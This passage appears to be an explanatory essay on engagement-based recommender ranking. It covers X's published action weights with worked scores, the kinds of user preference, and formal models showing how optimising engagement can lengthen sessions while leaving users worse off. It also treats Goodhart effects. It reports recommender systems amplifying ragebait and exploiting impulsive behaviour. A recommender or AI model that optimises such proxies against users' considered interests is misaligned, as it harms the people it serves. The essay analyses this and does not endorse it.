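# Engagement as a training target for recommenders, and how to check a learned model of one person's preferences

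## What recommenders are trained on and what counts as a preference

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for a particular user from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Social feeds, video apps, news pages and shops all use them. Most large recommenders predict what the user will do with each item, such as click it, like it, reply to it or watch it to the end. Such recorded behaviour is usually called engagement, and engagement-based ranking orders items by a weighted sum of predicted engagement.

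Platforms work this way because behaviour is very easy to record and because nobody uses a system that produces no engagement. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, made the second point in a text reposted by Preamble, and added that it holds whether the money comes from advertising, subscriptions or donations. Even the BBC ranks by engagement. But people also click on things they later wish they had skipped. An extract from WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* cites clickbait as proof that a click does not make an item good.

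### How a feed is produced

X (formerly Twitter) has published much of the code behind its default "For You" feed. The accompanying documentation (X, 2026) describes a sequence fairly typical of the industry.

The system first gathers candidates. One component holds recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another searches the rest of the site by turning the user's characteristics and history into a list of numbers, doing the same for every post, and retrieving the posts whose numbers match the user's most closely. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's unofficial reading of the code with the help of AI, gives a rough idea of the scale: the pool holds a few thousand posts, of which 50 survive scoring and 35 reach the screen.

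A neural network then takes the user's engagement history and one candidate post, and estimates the probability of each of several actions, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking and lingering, as well as muting, blocking and reporting. Engineers train the network on logs of what users did after seeing each post, adjusting it until its probabilities fit the logs. Engagement is therefore both the evidence about the user and what the network is trained to predict.

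The last main step turns the probabilities into one number:

score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ · P(a | u, i)

Here u is the user, i the item, a an action, P(a | u, i) the predicted probability that this user takes that action on this item, and wₐ the weight on the action. Items with higher scores appear higher in the feed. The network predicts the probabilities, but employees usually choose the weights, using A/B tests (trials in which random groups of users get different versions), user surveys and their own judgement, according to *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023). A leaked TikTok formula has the same form, except that one term uses expected playing time instead of a probability.

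Two invented posts show how much a post's score depends on the weights. Post A is a provocative remark about a local political row, and Post B is a clear guide to filling in a tax form. Suppose the network makes the predictions below for one viewer. The 2023 column uses Twitter's revised weights for likes, reposts and replies, from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, and sets link copying to zero. The 2026 column uses the weights X released in August 2026, as listed in Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

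| Action | Probability, Post A | Probability, Post B | Weight, 2023 | Weight, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 0.03 | 0.005 | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0 | 20 |

With the 2023 weights:

- Post A: 0.020 + 0.010 + 0.405 = 0.435
- Post B: 0.030 + 0.015 + 0.0675 = 0.1125

With the 2026 weights:

- Post A: 0.020 + 0.010 + 0.150 + 0.020 = 0.200
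- Post B: 0.030 + 0.015 + 0.025 + 0.200 = 0.270

The order reverses even though the posts, the viewer and the predictions are the same. The argument ranks higher under the first set of weights because replies dominate the sum, while the guide ranks higher under the second because people who find something useful tend to send it to someone.

The full 2026 list also includes large negative weights, such as −234 for a report. Some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. According to Antipov, X corrected them the next day with a note in the code explaining that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of likes or reports already received. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the score. If Post A's chance of a report is 0.00004, a thousandth of its chance of a like, the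 report term subtracts about 0.009 from the score, roughly half of what the like term adds.

The recommender then makes some adjustments to the sum. A post from an account the viewer does not follow keeps 75 per cent of its score, and further posts by the same author lose progressively more. If our viewer does not follow the author of the tax guide, the guide's score drops from 0.270 to 0.2025 and its lead over the political row almost disappears.

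### From star ratings to engagement

The earliest recommenders asked people for ratings. GroupLens, built in the mid-1990s to help readers cope with the Usenet discussion boards, let them rate a post with a single keystroke and predicted how highly each reader would rate a new post from the ratings of similar readers. Netflix began with star ratings for films. According to the history that Preamble reposted, it was hard to get people to rate every post they read or film they watched. Designers turned to behavior they could record without asking for ratings, such as clicks on headlines and purchases, and by the mid-2000s Google News was choosing stories based on a reader's click history.

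Besides being a practical problem, scarce data makes predictions less accurate. Part of a model's prediction error is sampling error, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples the model has learned from, so a signal with a hundred times as many records has about a tenth of the sampling error. A star rating may be more informative about a film than a viewing is, but still be the worse guide if there are hardly any ratings. Milli and colleagues say Netflix came to rely more on viewing and less on ratings because viewing data is more plentiful.

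A click is a flawed signal because the user makes it before seeing the item. Watch time records some of what happens after the click, and large platforms have added it to formulas that also include clicks, comments and other signals. YouTube at one point put less emphasis on views and more on likes and dislikes to discourage misleading video titles.

Recommenders have mostly moved away from ratings and single signals, but the mix of signals they use is still changing. Twitter published its formula in 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, noted with approval in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* that the formula appeared to leave out passive behaviour such as pausing over a post. He thought that ranking on such behaviour would favour material people cannot help staring at. By 2026 X was predicting how long users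 would pause over a post. In JOPR's reading of the code, each predicted second of viewing has a weight of 0.004. Ten seconds would therefore add 0.04 to a post's score, twice what Post A gets from its likes, if the seconds enter the sum unscaled. The developer warns that they may not.

### What the platforms disclose

Twitter's 2023 formula was, by Narayanan's account, the first that a major social media platform had published. It was not in the code, because engineers change the weights so often that they store them elsewhere, and Twitter had to release them separately. The first version counted a reply as much as 27 reposts, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. The revised figure was 13.5, and by August 2026 it was 5.

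X released more of its recommender in 2026. The May release included a pipeline that outsiders could run, with a small pretrained model. The 13 August release added the working weights, the code that trains and serves the ranking model, and the rules that limit a post's visibility. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the systems that use its Grok language model to predict whether a post breaks the rules, saying spammers would exploit them. X supplied synthetic data for experiments with the training code.

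From this, an outsider can learn how much a predicted reply counts, but not why a given person saw a given post, since that depends on models trained on private records. An outsider also cannot confirm from the code that the live service uses the same numbers. Still, the public knows less about TikTok, whose formula became public through a leak, and about Facebook, where the best-known detail (emoji reactions weighted five times as much as an ordinary like) is several years old. No disclosure of this kind, however complete, could settle whether the weighted actions are the right ones to optimize for.

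### Target, proxy and three senses of preference

The target is what the designer wants the system to achieve, which here is value to the user as the user would judge it. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the target during training. Every action in the scoring formula is a proxy, and so is the weighted sum.

Milli and colleagues write down what separates the two. In their model the system's prediction for behaviour j on item i is

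yⱼ(i) = v(i) + bⱼ(i) + eⱼ(i) + ξⱼ(i)

The first term, v(i), is how much the user would value the item on reflection. The second is a bias, the user's inclination to click, say, for reasons other than value. The third is the effort the item's producer has put into eliciting the behaviour, for instance by writing a teasing headline. The last is the error from learning on limited data. Only v(i) is the target. More data shrinks only the last term, so a platform can become extremely good at predicting clicks without getting any closer to what its users value.

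On 18 August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait", posts designed to anger them, because people who replied angrily were shown more of it (quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, 2026). This could happen even if the predictor were perfectly accurate, because angry and grateful replies look alike in the log. X responded by raising the weight on replies to friends' posts, which is a guess about which replies people value.

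"What the user prefers" is an unclear target unless one specifies the kind of preference. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does. A stated preference is what the person reports when asked. A reflective preference is what the person would choose or endorse after informed thought.

Imagine a man who opens a video app in bed at eleven, meaning to watch one clip, and watches forty minutes of car crashes. His revealed preference is for car crashes. The next morning, he ticks science documentaries in the app's survey because he thinks of himself as someone who watches them, though he gave up on the last six within five minutes. If he went through a month of his viewing history on a free Sunday and considered what those evenings had been worth to him, he might decide that he wants twenty minutes of stand-up comedy and then sleep, rather than car crashes or documentaries.

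The log is poor evidence of his preferences because he was choosing when tired, and only from the videos the app showed him. The survey is also poor evidence, because a quick answer can describe the person he would like to be. This second problem is easy to miss because writers on recommenders often treat what people say and what they would think on reflection as the same thing. Milli and colleagues, for example, refer to users' "stated, reflective preferences". Reflective preference is the closest of the three to the target, but it is the only one that leaves no record, because the Sunday never took place.

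It is fair to question how much authority the Sunday verdict deserves. A rested man can underrate how much he needs something mindless when he is tired, and an outsider who claims to know what he would want "on reflection" may be passing off their own taste as his. These are reasons to work out carefully what the man would conclude, and to leave the conclusion to him, but they don't make the forty minutes of car crashes any better as evidence of what he values.

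### Models of one person

A designer who accepts this and wants to rank by something nearer to the target cannot ask each user to deliberate over several thousand candidates. The platform would need a preference model, a learned function that predicts what one person would choose or how they would rate an option. In a common form, the model assigns each option x a number f(x) for that person, and the predicted probability of choosing x over y is 1 / (1 + exp(−(f(x) − f(y)))). If the two numbers are equal, the probability is one half, and if f(x) is 2 higher than f(y), it is about 0.88.

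A newer way to get such a model is to give a language model detailed information about one real person, such as survey answers, an interview transcript or years of messages, and have it answer new questions as that person would. The result is called a digital twin. In principle, one could ask the twin of the man in bed whether he would be glad on Sunday to have seen each clip in the pool, get an immediate, fluent answer every time, and rank the clips by those answers.

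Engineers can test X's ranking model against the log, but they can't test a twin's claim about the man's Sunday judgement that way. If the ranking model gives a 4 per cent chance of a like to each of 10,000 showings, there should be about 400 likes, and 900 would mean that something is wrong. The log serves as ground truth, the correct answer against which a prediction is scored. It has no entry for the man's Sunday judgement, because nobody ever asked him, and it is doubtful whether the behaviour it does record should count as evidence of what he prefers. Marking the twin down for failing to predict his engagement with the car crashes would turn it back into an engagement model. This leaves open what a model of the user can be checked against, if behaviour is not the target.

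## When engagement rises while the user is worse off

The man who watched forty minutes of car crashes stayed far longer than he had planned, so by the platform's measure his session was very good. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model how a platform can lengthen such sessions while the viewer gets less and less out of them. The platform in their model tries to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay, and it assumes that they stay because they are enjoying themselves.

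### Two selves in one session

The model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, who go through a feed together, one item at a time. It has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self still wants more.
- W is the outside option, meaning what the user gives up by spending the time on one more item. For the man in bed it is mostly sleep.
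- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, though each still costs W.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. When that happens, the user goes straight on to the next item without deciding anything.

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness" and q its "span." "Moreish" is a British word for food that makes people want another bite.

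A session has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough. There is always a first item, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the expected length is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1−q). Each of these items brings a net v − W. In the second phase the user would like to leave but can do so only when an item fails to grip the impulsive self. There is one unwanted item with probability p, another with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1−p), and each costs W. Together:

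expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

expected net utility = (v−W)/(1−q) − Wp/(1−p)

These match the paper's expressions, except for one condition. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, anticipating what the impulsive self will do. If the second formula is negative, the user doesn't open the app, and session length and utility are both zero.

Suppose W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8. The first phase then lasts five items on average and is worth 2.5. The table shows what happens when the content becomes more moreish. The last row shows what happens when it holds the reflective self's interest for longer.

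| p | q | Items per session | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9, if the user came | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |

A user with foresight never has the nine-item session, because he quits once p passes about 0.714, where the session lasts 7.5 items and his utility is zero. If a platform raises p gradually, sessions grow from 6 items to 7.5, and then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and remark that people who publicly announce they are deleting their accounts are often the platform's heaviest users. They also prove that when p is the only thing a platform can change, the value that gives the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility.

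Whether the user leaves depends on how accurately he estimates what a visit will be worth, though he doesn't have to know p or q. If p has risen to 0.8 and he still believes it is 0.5, he will keep coming back for sessions that he expects to be worth 1.5 but that leave him worse off by 1.5. A platform that is reassured when its users return is relying on them to judge the worth of a visit better than many people do.

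### Why session length cannot tell the two changes apart

Suppose again that p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, which gives sessions of six items and a utility of 1.5. Raising p to 0.7 lengthens sessions to 7.3 items but cuts utility to 0.17. Raising q to about 0.84 instead produces the same session length but raises utility to 2.17. An A/B test on session length would show the same improvement for both changes.

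More detailed records of session length would not help. The length is the sum of two waiting times, one depending on q and the other on p, so swapping p and q leaves the distribution of lengths unchanged. Take two invented feeds whose items are worth 3 each, with W still at 1. Feed A has p = 0.5 and q = 0.75, and Feed B has p = 0.75 and q = 0.5. Both have the same distribution of session lengths, with an average of five items, but a session on Feed A is worth 7 and one on Feed B is worth 1.

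A platform needs some other kind of evidence, and the model suggests what to look for. One possibility is to ask a small sample of users how they feel about the session they have just finished, and to compare the answers across sessions of different lengths. According to the model, the two feeds would give these average utilities:

| Length of session | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 item | 2 | 2 |
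| 5 items | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 items | 14.5 | −1.5 |

A long session on Feed A usually means that the reflective self was interested for a long time, whereas on Feed B it usually means that the user could not stop. Kleinberg and colleagues prove the general result that, among sufficiently long sessions, utility rises with length if q is greater than p and falls if p is greater than q.

The platform could also interrupt people, for example by replacing one item in ten with a suggestion to take a break. The suggestion is worth nothing, never appeals to the impulsive self and hardly reduces the reflective self's interest (say p = 0 and q = 0.95). In the model, a feed that mixes several kinds of content behaves like one with the weighted average of their values. Sessions on Feed A would barely change, going from 5 items to 5.2, and utility would fall a little, from 7 to 6.6, because the breaks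 are a nuisance. On Feed B, sessions would shrink to 4.3 items and utility would rise from 1 to 1.7. Autoplay does the opposite, giving the reflective self fewer chances to step in. If switching it on lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

The platform can also count the people who do not visit. With v = 1.5 and q = 0.8, anyone whose time is worth less than 1.25 per item will visit when p is 0.5, but the limit drops to about 1.02 when p is 0.7. As p rises, the people with the best alternatives leave first. An average over those who still visit can therefore rise while the platform drives users away, which is a good reason to report the number of active users alongside session length.

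### The content manifold

A platform cannot set p directly. It chooses things it can observe, such as topic, video length or thumbnail style, and each choice comes with some combination of p, q and v that it cannot observe. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations a platform can reach the content manifold. In their food analogy, people eat more whether a cook makes the salads or the crisps more appealing, but they may well be better off if it's the salads and probably not if it's the crisps.

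Gripping videos are often more enjoyable too. Suppose that v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + p, while q stays at 0.8 and W at 1.

| p | Items per session | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.55 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.87 | 11.9 | 0 |

Up to p = 0.55, longer sessions go with higher user utility. Beyond that, sessions nearly double in length while utility falls to zero. A team that compared session length with a satisfaction survey early on would have found that the two agreed, and might have kept relying on session length long after they stopped agreeing. The check is valid only for the range of content on which the team ran it.

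Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the feed with the longest sessions is not the best one for the user, it must be more moreish than the best feed, or have a longer span and a lower value per item, or both. The second can happen even if the user never acts on impulse. For example, suppose a viewer's time is otherwise worth 1 per item. A good repair video that lasts two items and is worth 3 per item leaves the viewer a gain of 4. A padded series that lasts ten items and is worth 1.3 per item leaves a gain of only 3, but the platform records five times the engagement.

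They also give conditions under which engagement does serve the user: no content is very moreish, and all of it has roughly the same value per item. If p never exceeds some ceiling P, and the average value of every kind of content lies within d of a common figure v₀, then choosing the feed with the longest sessions costs the user at most

2d × (session length on the best feed) + P(v₀ + d)/(1 − P)

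With P = 0.1, d = 0.05, v₀ = 1.5 and a best feed that holds people for six items, a user can lose at most about 0.77. With P = 0.5, the limit rises to 2.15, which is almost uninformative. Both conditions involve quantities that the engagement log doesn't record, so a platform cannot use the log to show that it satisfies them.

### Users who choose well and still lose out

Some of the harm to users does not come from poor self-control. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) assumes that users always take the option they value most. In its model, the platform shows two items on each visit, and the user takes one or goes elsewhere. Popular items have about the same value for everyone, while niche items are very valuable to a few people and have negative value for the rest.

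Suppose a popular item is worth 1 to every user, a niche item is worth 99 to one user in a hundred and −1 to the rest, and the outside option is worth 0, all with some random variation from visit to visit. If the platform shows two popular items, the user takes one of them 84 per cent of the time. If it swaps one for a niche item, the figure drops to 76 per cent for most users and rises to almost 100 per cent for the enthusiast. Overall engagement falls, because the enthusiast is only one person in a hundred and can add at most 16 percentage points. But the enthusiast's gain adds nearly 1 to the average utility of all hundred users, which is only 1.86 when the platform shows nothing but popular items. Engagement doesn't reflect the size of that gain because it records only whether a user preferred something on the platform to leaving, not by how much.

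A platform might hope to find its enthusiasts over repeated visits and profit from them later. Besbes and colleagues prove that, however much weight the platform gives to future visits, showing only popular items maximises engagement if enthusiasts are rare enough. Their alternative policy is to show one popular item and one niche item, track which the user chooses, and return to two popular items if the choices suggest that the user has no taste for the niche. When each visit counts 1 per cent less than the one before, this policy lowers engagement by 0.12 per cent and raises utility by 53.4 per cent. If only the first visit matters, it lowers engagement by 10.6 per cent and raises utility by 29.3 per cent.

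The 53 per cent figure depends on the model's set-up and is not a forecast for any real platform. Nearly all of it goes to the enthusiasts, and it stays large because enthusiasts in the model are keener when they are rarer. With the other distributions of taste tested, engagement and utility conflicted only where a small enough group held most of the value. The remedy is still interesting because it doesn't require measuring utility. In this model, people's choices are reliable evidence of what they value, but the platform has never offered them the right things to choose from.

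### Temptation and what the user would otherwise do

In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) explain why a platform that tries to help the reflective self by simply recommending whatever is best for the user often fails. One of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The same author finally saw the film on a fifteen-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

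In their model every option has an enrichment, which is its real value to the user, and a temptation, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

When λ is below one half, temptation counts for more. Options outside the platform also have scores and compete with those on it. The options below come from the paper's examples, with invented numbers and λ = 0.25.

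| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on language models | 8 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Outside the platform: online gambling | −2 | 5 | 3.25 |
| Outside the platform: exam revision | 9 | 1 | 3 |

A woman will gamble online if nothing on the platform appeals to her more. If the platform recommends only the lecture, she gambles and ends up with −2. If it recommends the science show, she watches it and gets 5. If it recommends the cat videos as well, she watches those instead and gets 1. The extra option leaves her 4 worse off, whereas in the usual theory it cannot hurt her because she is free to ignore it.

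For a student who ought to be revising, the science show does harm, because it beats revision on choice score and leaves her with 5 when she could have had 9. The platform does best to recommend the lecture, which she will turn down, or nothing. The general rule is to recommend the item with the highest value of

P(user picks it) × its enrichment + P(user does not) × average enrichment of the outside option

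Anwar and colleagues prove that applying this rule one round at a time is also the best policy over many rounds, provided the platform knows everything except the user's current outside option. A real platform would have to estimate enrichment and temptation from choices and ratings together. For this estimate, Anwar and colleagues assume that people give enrichment more weight when rating an item than when picking one. The platform would also have to survey users about what they do elsewhere, because few engagement logs could include that information.

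The evidence so far comes from simulations. With 1,000 artificial users and 250 items, the rule gave users more enrichment than ranking by enrichment alone, by temptation alone, by ratings or by clicks, even when the platform had to estimate the quantities. When the outside options were poor, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings because it kept people away from something worse. Another test used real film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, which doesn't record what people were choosing between. The researchers therefore simulated the choices, fitted their model to them and treated the fitted model as the truth. A method should do well when it is tested on data simulated from its own assumptions, so the result doesn't show whether real viewers behave this way.

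They limit their claims to services such as YouTube and Netflix, where people pick from a menu. On a social feed, showing users a post is almost the same as having them consume it, so the model of Kleinberg and colleagues fits better. Kleinberg and colleagues also extend their model to menus, where each additional thumbnail is another chance to tempt the user's impulsive self. The menu size that maximizes engagement is usually larger than the one that is best for the user, though they found a case where it is smaller.

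If recommending nothing is sometimes best, a recommender needs a rule for when to make no suggestion. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, tested two such rules on simulated city dwellers looking for somewhere to go. The first makes a suggestion only if the outing is likely enough to be worth the journey, and the second only if the user would probably not have found something much better alone. Each rule reduced the share of people whom the recommender left worse off by roughly 30 per cent. But when Uğurel and Yabe doubled the system's uncertainty about its users, the second rule, which is based on regret, did slightly more harm than ordinary recommendations, leaving 39 per cent of people worse off instead of 38.

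### Functional misalignment

Kleinberg and colleagues take the strength of the impulsive self as given. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, offers a reason why training on behaviour should favour it. Lerman defines functional misalignment as a systematic mismatch between what a system learns to do, which is to predict observable behaviour, and the human goals its predictions are supposed to serve. Quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and vary less between people. This is especially true when people have too much to look at, so a model trained for accuracy will learn these reactions first and best. Lerman adds two mechanisms, feedback between users and the system and effects that appear only across whole populations, and uses all three to explain political polarisation,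 harm to teenagers' mental health and the failure of crowds to find the best songs.

The position paper contains no new data, and Lerman acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes mental health problems. Lerman argues that more data will not close the gap between behaviour and value, which the equation of Milli and colleagues already implied. Lerman adds that the bias is towards whatever people do fastest, and that better prediction may make the problem worse.

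The claim is too broad, though. On salad-like content, better prediction of engagement does help the user. In the model of Besbes and colleagues, users gain a great deal when the platform collects only their choices, as long as it tries out a wider range of items. More behavioural data is useless or harmful when the behaviour misrepresents what people value, so a team has to find out whether it does before deciding whether to gather more.

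### Is it paternalistic to side with the reflective self?

Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate, without arguing for it, that the reflective self's preferences are the user's "actual" ones. One could object that this is paternalistic. A man is as much himself when he watches car crashes at eleven at night as when he reviews his viewing history on a Sunday, and the late-night self is the one who experiences the watching. If a designer substitutes their own taste for his, his choices alone could never prove the designer wrong, because a high enough temptation score can explain any choice.

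Anwar and colleagues reply that a platform cannot avoid taking sides, because ranking by engagement also serves one of the two selves, the impulsive one. They say that their recommender imposes no moral standard beyond the user's own desires, and they suggest letting people choose at the start between it and an engagement-based system. They are a little inconsistent about paternalism, though. They liken the design to "libertarian paternalism", Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's idea that institutions should steer people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise, but then deny that the design is really paternalistic.

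They seem to be right that no ranking is neutral, but this shows only that the platform has to choose, not that it should always choose what the reflective self prefers. That self might not prefer an austere feed anyway. In the example where gripping videos were also more enjoyable, the feed it liked best had p = 0.55, so more than half of the items led the viewer straight on to the next.

The stronger part of the reply is the offer of a choice. Anwar and colleagues are confident that everyone would choose their system, because they assume in their model that a person's reflective self makes the choice. Real people might well choose differently. If someone calmly picks the engagement-based feed after a fair description of both systems, a designer has little justification for overruling them.

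The objection is strongest when the platform decides for itself what is good for the user. To send the student back to her books, it would have to know that she has an exam, estimate what an hour of revision is worth to her and then deliberately show her something dull. This helps her keep to her own plan if she asked for it earlier, but otherwise the platform is acting on a guess about her life, and she may already have finished revising.

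## How optimisation and feedback widen the gap

A platform that has decided to serve the reflective self still needs a signal to rank by, and signals tend to get worse once a system optimises them. This is Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The name covers several effects. Random measurement error is enough to cause one of them. In the others, the ranking changes what appears on screen, how people behave or what they like.

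### Choosing the top of a noisy list

Suppose engagement and value to the user are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, both measured in standard deviations from the average item. An item's expected value is then half its engagement. Among 1,000 items drawn at random, the highest engagement is 3.2 on average, so the item with the most engagement has an expected value of 1.6. A platform that could measure value directly would pick an item with an average value of 3.2.

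The difference is luck, because an item usually needs a large error in its favour, as well as some merit, to come top of 1,000. About one winner in thirty is worth less than the average item. A bigger pool improves the pick but also widens the gap between it and the best item available. With 10 items, the top one by engagement is worth 0.77 and the best available is worth 1.54. With 10,000 items, the figures are 1.93 and 3.85.

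In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked when this kind of selection stops helping at all. They model the proxy as true value plus an independent error. If the error has very light tails, as a normal distribution does, and value has no upper limit, hard enough selection can bring any amount of value. If the error has heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a normal distribution, and value has much lighter tails, the expected value of the selected items eventually falls back to that of a randomly picked item as selection gets harder.

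The table compares two kinds of error with the same variance, which is set so that engagement and value have a correlation of 0.5. The heavy-tailed error follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Engagement of the item (standard deviations) | Expected value, normal error | Expected value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.70 |
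| 5 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.20 |

With normal error, a huge score almost always takes both luck and merit, because getting there on either alone is too unlikely. With heavy-tailed error, a single very large error can produce a huge score, so the score is weak evidence of merit. The top-scoring item out of 1,000 then has a merit of about 0.35 instead of 1.6, and the top-scoring item out of a million has only about 0.03. A team that knew only the correlation could not tell which column described its platform.

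A predicted probability of a like cannot exceed 1, which limits how far optimisation can widen the gap in a formula built from probabilities, but predicted watch time has no such limit. The independence assumption is also optimistic, because it excludes cases where the things that raise engagement make the user worse off.

### Attributes the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study that case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a designer cares about several attributes of the world that all compete for a limited resource, and gives an optimiser a proxy that includes only some of them. Their example is a recommender whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents by capping the sum of the squares of the four attributes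 at 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, because the other two are harder to measure.

Suppose the feed starts out chronological, with plenty of diversity and well-being. The optimiser then raises the two attributes in the proxy together, and the other two fall together to make room. This gives the following numbers.

| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total of all four |
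|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first half of the optimisation helps because revenue and engagement quality start low, and raising each a little barely reduces diversity. After the midpoint, the proxy keeps rising, but each further gain does more harm than good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. In the table that minimum is zero, so the damage is limited. They also prove that the total can fall arbitrarily low, whichever attributes the designer omits, if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough and every extreme state of the world is either impossible or bad. The second condition usually holds when attributes have diminishing returns. It fails if the designer would always accept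 one unit less diversity for one unit more revenue and the constraint allows exactly that trade. Optimising the proxy then does no harm.

The theorem assumes an optimiser that pursues a fixed proxy indefinitely. Real companies revise their metrics, and in the model a designer who keeps switching to whatever currently matters most can keep improving the total. But the designer has to notice when diversity has become more important than revenue, and the attributes in the example are missing from the proxy because they are hard to measure.

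### Creators and users respond

The posts and videos in the pool also change, because the people who make them learn what the ranking rewards. Suppose the author of the tax guide adds a provocative last line about people who cheat on their taxes. The chance of a reply rises from 0.005 to 0.02, and the chance that a reader copies the link falls from 0.01 to 0.005 because the guide is now slightly embarrassing to share. Under Twitter's 2023 weights, the guide's score almost triples, from 0.1125 to 0.315. Under X's 2026 weights, it drops from 0.270 to 0.245. The added line doesn't make the guide more useful, but it raises or lowers the score depending on the weights.

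This is why a correlation measured before the weights change may not hold afterwards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for engagement and can invest in both quality and tricks. In equilibrium, better content also uses more tricks, and engagement-based ranking can leave users worse off than random recommendations.

Users respond too, since many of them know roughly how a feed works. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how far ahead someone must think for steering a recommender to be worthwhile. In one example, a woman wants calm music while she works but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. She decides whether to start listening, but her impulsive side determines how long she continues. She listens to the singer for longer, so a service that maximises engagement plays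 the singer. To change this, she has to refuse to listen, which means going without music for the moment.

Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her at each step and the singer is worth 8, and that a single refusal gets her calm music from then on. Let γ be the factor by which she discounts each later step. Accepting the singer every time is worth 8/(1−γ), while refusing once is worth 10γ/(1−γ), so refusing pays only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1−γ), the number of steps ahead that she effectively takes into account. It must exceed

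r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

where r is the value of each kind of music to her. Here the answer is 5 steps. If the singer were worth 9.5, it would be 20, because she would be giving up almost as much as she could gain. A listener with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, and to the service she looks just like someone who prefers the singer.

The threshold applies to users of a type too rare to affect what the service plays by default. A small button for showing disinterest lowers it. If the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does and pressing the button lowers her payoff by 1, the required horizon drops from 5 steps to 3.5, because she can show her preference and still listen to the singer some of the time. The model assumes that users know what each option is worth to them and that the service already knows how every type of user behaves. Both assumptions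 probably make steering easier in the model than in practice.

A log is hard to interpret when people behave strategically. When the woman skips a song she loves because she doesn't want twenty more like it, the service records a dislike. Other people engage with things they don't care for to benefit somebody else. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided something to influence other people's feeds. Readers have organised on TikTok, for instance, to boost books by marginalised authors.

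Fedorova and colleagues model a recommender that can learn only the strongest patterns in a table of users and items. In an invented example, a hundred readers engage only with a bestseller and four others engage only with a niche book, each at level 5. A pattern's strength is its singular value, which roughly measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. The bestseller pattern has a strength of 50 and the niche pattern 10. If the recommender ignores patterns with a strength below 20, it shows everyone the bestseller.

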